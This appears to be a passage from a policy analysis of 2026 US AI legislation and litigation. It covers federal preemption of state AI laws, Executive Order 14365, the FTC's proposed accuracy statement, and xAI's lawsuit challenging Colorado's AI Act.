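On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released draft text on December 2. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require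 developers to get approval before releasing advanced models and, like the SAFE AI Act, would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Federal preemption still had support in the Senate in the autumn. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws the bill would override.

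The November 2026 elections made a ceiling harder to pass. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair, and Republicans will no longer be able to put a moratorium into a reconciliation bill alone. But Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Not all Democrats reject a ceiling, and half of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors were Democrats. Congress could still agree to a compromise that trades federal safety rules for some preemption.

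### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of complying with differing state rules. If a vendor sells a hiring tool in Denver, Chicago and Dallas, its customers must provide explanations in Colorado and notices in Illinois, while Texas requires neither from private employers. The vendor could design the tool to meet the strictest state's rules, but then Colorado's legislature would in effect be setting policy for Texas.

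This argument is strongest for laws on hiring, lending and housing, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place, and weaker for laws on frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical to California's, so a developer that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. Illinois's audit requirement is an exception, and later states might add other requirements.

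Fixed costs hurt small firms most. A $100,000 legal bill is 5 percent of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales but trivial for Google. This is a reasonable complaint about California's AB 2013, which has no size threshold, but it has little bearing on frontier rules. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the act for covering only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

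Competition with China comes up in nearly every version of the case for preemption. If state rules delay American models or discourage companies from using them, Chinese developers gain time. The argument depends on the size of the delay, and state laws on frontier models probably cause little. Bullock calls California's law, in force since January 2026, a light-touch statute with very few obligations, and notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety framework.

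Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, that states lack the capacity to supervise frontier developers. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. This argument supports passing a federal law, but not barring states from setting stricter rules, because the federal law would provide the same expertise either way.

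The industry's best-known figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 he put the benefit of preemption to the federal budget at roughly $600 billion over the years to 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions that state laws slow adoption, that preemption would speed it up, and that the added productivity would raise taxable income.

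The estimate implies a large gain in output. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1 percent of what the US economy is likely to produce over the decade. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but this count gives minor and broad laws equal weight. The revenue estimate predates Colorado's repeal of its 2024 Act, which removed some of the most demanding duties in any state. It also covers preemption of state AI laws in general, so it does not measure what the much narrower FRONTIER Act would save.

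### The case against preemption

Opponents of the moratorium objected most to the lack of any federal replacement. A rejected applicant in Colorado would have lost the right to an explanation and gained nothing in exchange. If the Commerce Department enforces it well, the FRONTIER Act would largely resolve this objection for frontier developers by replacing state duties with comparable or stronger federal ones. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Under a federal ceiling, a state that thought federal supervision too weak could enforce the federal rules but could not write stricter ones.

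States have also acted first, with California, New York and Illinois regulating frontier developers while Congress was still debating whether to stop them. Bullock finds that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced that law, and Congress would have had no working example to copy. States can also correct mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its Act before enforcing it. A permanent ceiling would stop states from experimenting in the areas it covered, even if AI systems changed in ways the federal rules did not anticipate.

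Much of the resistance came from state officials, including Republicans. During the 2025 fight, 40 attorneys general from both parties, 260 state legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Their opposition crosses party lines partly because preemption takes power from every state government. That opposition also gives Republicans in Congress a reason to prefer a federal floor. Maloy welcomed the SAFE AI Act because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

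## Attempts to override state laws by executive order and lawsuit

After Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold money from some states, and look for federal rules that might displace state ones. Its most visible results have been a federal intervention in a lawsuit against Colorado and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Neither has yet led a court to strike down a state law.

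### What the order directs

The White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that state laws create 50 different sets of rules, that some push companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. It singles out only Colorado's 2024 Act, which it claims may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

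The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Justice Department created it in January 2026. The department's intervention against Colorado in April appears to be its first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

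The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include any laws that make models alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The department appears to have missed the deadline, delaying the order's plans for broadband money and a federal disclosure standard, which both depend on the list.

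States on the list are to lose their "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband construction. These funds total about $21 billion nationally, or half the programme. The order also requires every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

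Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules. The order sets no date for a decision. The FTC had until March 11 to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. It published a proposal on July 1.

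Finally, the order asked White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation, which became the March 2026 framework. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most matters of data-centre infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so the Task Force could still sue over a child-safety law and the Commerce Department could put one on its list.

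The White House also pressured state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leadership that it firmly opposed HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, and considered it beyond repair. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. It died when the session ended in March. The White House had no legal power to block the bill, and other objections may have contributed to its failure. But Republican legislators had political reasons to listen, and the order had given every state a financial reason to do so.

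### Why the order cannot displace state law by itself

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so a state law that conflicts with the President's policy stays in force. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their procedural rules and comply with an international court's judgment. Executive Order 14365 calls on Congress to pass a national standard and directs agencies to act within existing law, but does not claim the power to override state laws itself.

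Agencies can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given them the authority. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general made this point to the FTC, citing a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from overriding state telephone regulation. The FCC would face the same objection over AI. Two months before the order, TechFreedom (2025) argued that courts would not let the FCC override AI laws that have no direct impact on communications networks. This is more persuasive than the same argument from a state, because TechFreedom is a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws.

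The federal government can also put pressure on states by withholding grants. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, they relate to the grant's purpose, and the sum at stake is not so large that states have no real choice. An agency needs Congress's permission to add its own conditions. The BEAD statute does not mention state AI laws, and the Senate voted to remove the 2025 provision that would have tied broadband money to them. Courts are wary of inferring much from failed proposals, but the vote makes it harder to argue that the Commerce Department already had this power. The executive order withholds the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the law may permit little withholding.

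### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The administration can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution. Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The order refers to this limit where it criticizes laws that reach beyond state borders.

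*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed how challengers can use this limit. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all pork sold in California comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost of changing their barns. The Supreme Court still rejected the farmers' challenge, and all nine justices agreed that no general rule forbids state laws with large effects outside the state.

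Challengers can still make two arguments. The first is that a law favours local companies over outsiders, which nearly always makes it invalid, but the Colorado, Texas and California laws apply to local and outside developers alike. The second is that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices kept that test in *Ross*, and four of them would have let the farmers try to meet it.

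A developer might have a better chance in court than the pork farmers did if a state regulated how developers train their models. Training a separate model for one state could cost far more than separating two supplies of pork, so the state's rule would in practice apply nationwide. This argument is weaker against Colorado's 2026 law, because a vendor can send documentation to an employer in Denver, and the employer can send explanations to rejected applicants, without changing the product sold in Dallas.

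### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) tries to find a conflict between state laws and a statute that Congress has already passed. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

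1. AI companies advertise their systems as giving the best answers they can, so consumers reasonably expect accuracy.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal, without clearly telling consumers, is probably deceiving them. Ordinary errors do not count, because the company did not choose them.
3. Colorado's law presses companies to avoid outputs that might lead to a disparate impact, including through a customer's foreseeable use of them. To comply, a company may have to make its outputs less accurate.
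4. A state cannot require a company to deceive consumers when federal law forbids it, so the state law is preempted to the extent of the conflict.

The third step assumes that reducing a disparate impact makes a system less accurate, but whether it does depends on the facts. Take the hiring tool that passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Suppose its decisions are correct for everyone in group A and for everyone it passes in group B. If 60 people in group B would do the job well, the tool wrongly rejects 20 of them, and passing those 20 would raise its accuracy across all 200 applicants from 90 to 100 percent. If only 40 would, the tool already makes no errors, and passing another 20 would reduce its accuracy to 90 percent.

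The FTC's argument works only in the second case. Even then, Colorado's 2024 Act probably would not have required the change, because it covered only unlawful discrimination, and an employer can generally defend a test that measures what the job requires. The FTC could reply that a vendor rarely knows which case it is in and may close the gap to be safe. That concern is reasonable, but it does not show that the law requires inaccurate outputs.

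The theory fits Colorado's 2026 law even less well. In a footnote to its proposal, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but claims that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The new law dropped the duties of care and testing, and the notices, explanations and human reviews it requires don't change the tool's scores. Companies in Colorado still face liability under ordinary anti-discrimination law, as do companies in every other state. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into federal employment law in 1991, so if avoiding disparate impacts deceives consumers, that law encourages the same deception.

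Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, identifies a separate weakness in step four. The FTC accepts that a company can prevent deception by clearly and prominently disclosing that its system puts other goals ahead of what users expect. A company could therefore comply with both laws by telling customers how it adjusts its outputs. That leaves the FTC with obstacle preemption, the doctrine that a state law must yield if it frustrates Congress's purposes. Courts have narrowed this doctrine, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

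EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including civil rights law, so compliance cannot deceive them. This is only partly convincing, because a customer may expect a vendor to obey the law without knowing how the law affects the product. EPIC also cites a poll in which 75 percent of respondents favoured making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows support for such rules, but it is weak evidence of what buyers assume when they use a product.

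EPIC's better argument comes from the FTC's own record. In 2023 the FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a facial recognition system that the agency said particularly harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. The FTC also complained that Rite Aid had failed to test whether the system's matches were accurate. It treated accuracy and protection from discrimination as compatible, and faulted the company for neglecting both.

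Other critics dispute the premise that a model has a neutral output that a state could distort. The Massachusetts Attorney General's letter notes that developers already shape outputs by choosing data and training methods, for example to stop a model from helping someone build weapons. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which outputs are accurate enough.

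The FTC (2026) approved the proposed AI statement 2 to 0 and took comments until July 31. The official record still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. It later issued a separate statement on disparate impact, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Even a final AI statement would not suspend Colorado's law. A court would still have to accept the preemption argument, perhaps when a company raised it as a defence against the state.

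### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 Act against it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and favouring some viewpoints, regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce, left its key terms too vague, and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

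The free-speech claim is probably stronger for some AI products than for others. A chatbot's answer to a political question looks like speech, and a state that dictated its content would face serious constitutional objections. A score that ranks job applicants is closer to a hiring practice, which states have regulated for decades. The Act also required companies to publish statements about discrimination risks. Courts often uphold requirements to disclose plain facts about a product but are stricter when a state requires a company to express a contested opinion.

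The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the judge agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to intervene in equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important, so the department did not need the executive order to join.

The Justice Department made two equal protection arguments. It argued first that Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex in order to equalize results. Employers and other deployers that had to monitor results by group, the department wrote in its complaint, would be "pressured to adjust their AI systems to eliminate the disparities" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). It also objected that the Act exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

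The objection to the exemption is easier to defend, because it concerns a distinction in the Act's own text. The argument about pressure would reach much further, since federal employment law also gives employers a reason to watch for unequal results. The Supreme Court has never held that this makes federal employment law unconstitutional. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law, but warned that they must not push defendants into using racial quotas. Colorado could argue that a company can fix a bad test without giving anyone a preference, for example by dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job.

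No court has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the Act, with Colorado's agreement. The judge gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not find that the Act was probably unconstitutional. Polis signed the replacement law 17 days later. The lawsuit may have added pressure to finish the bill, but the order mentioned possible replacement legislation, so the parties already knew that a new law might be coming.

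The order also covers the new law, SB 26-189. According to the docket, it bars enforcement of the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from the 2026 legislative session. The complaint still challenges only the 2024 Act. As of November 16, the docket listed no amended complaint and no motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued.

xAI must file that motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on the motion. For example, if Colorado adopted the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI would have until January 28, 2027, to file. If the court then ruled on April 1, the order would protect companies from enforcement over anything they did before April 16.

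The order appears to protect every company the law covers, because its wording is not limited to xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, so a Denver employer that sends rejected applicants no explanation in January 2027 will face no penalty under it unless the court changes the order. The order in effect gives a grace period to the business groups that had asked Colorado for one.

To keep the law blocked after that, xAI will need arguments against the new text. The equal protection case relied mainly on the duties to prevent and monitor discrimination, which end on January 1. xAI could still argue that the required explanations are compelled speech or that the law burdens interstate commerce. It would also have to show that the law affects its own business, which may be hard because general chatbots can qualify for an exemption.
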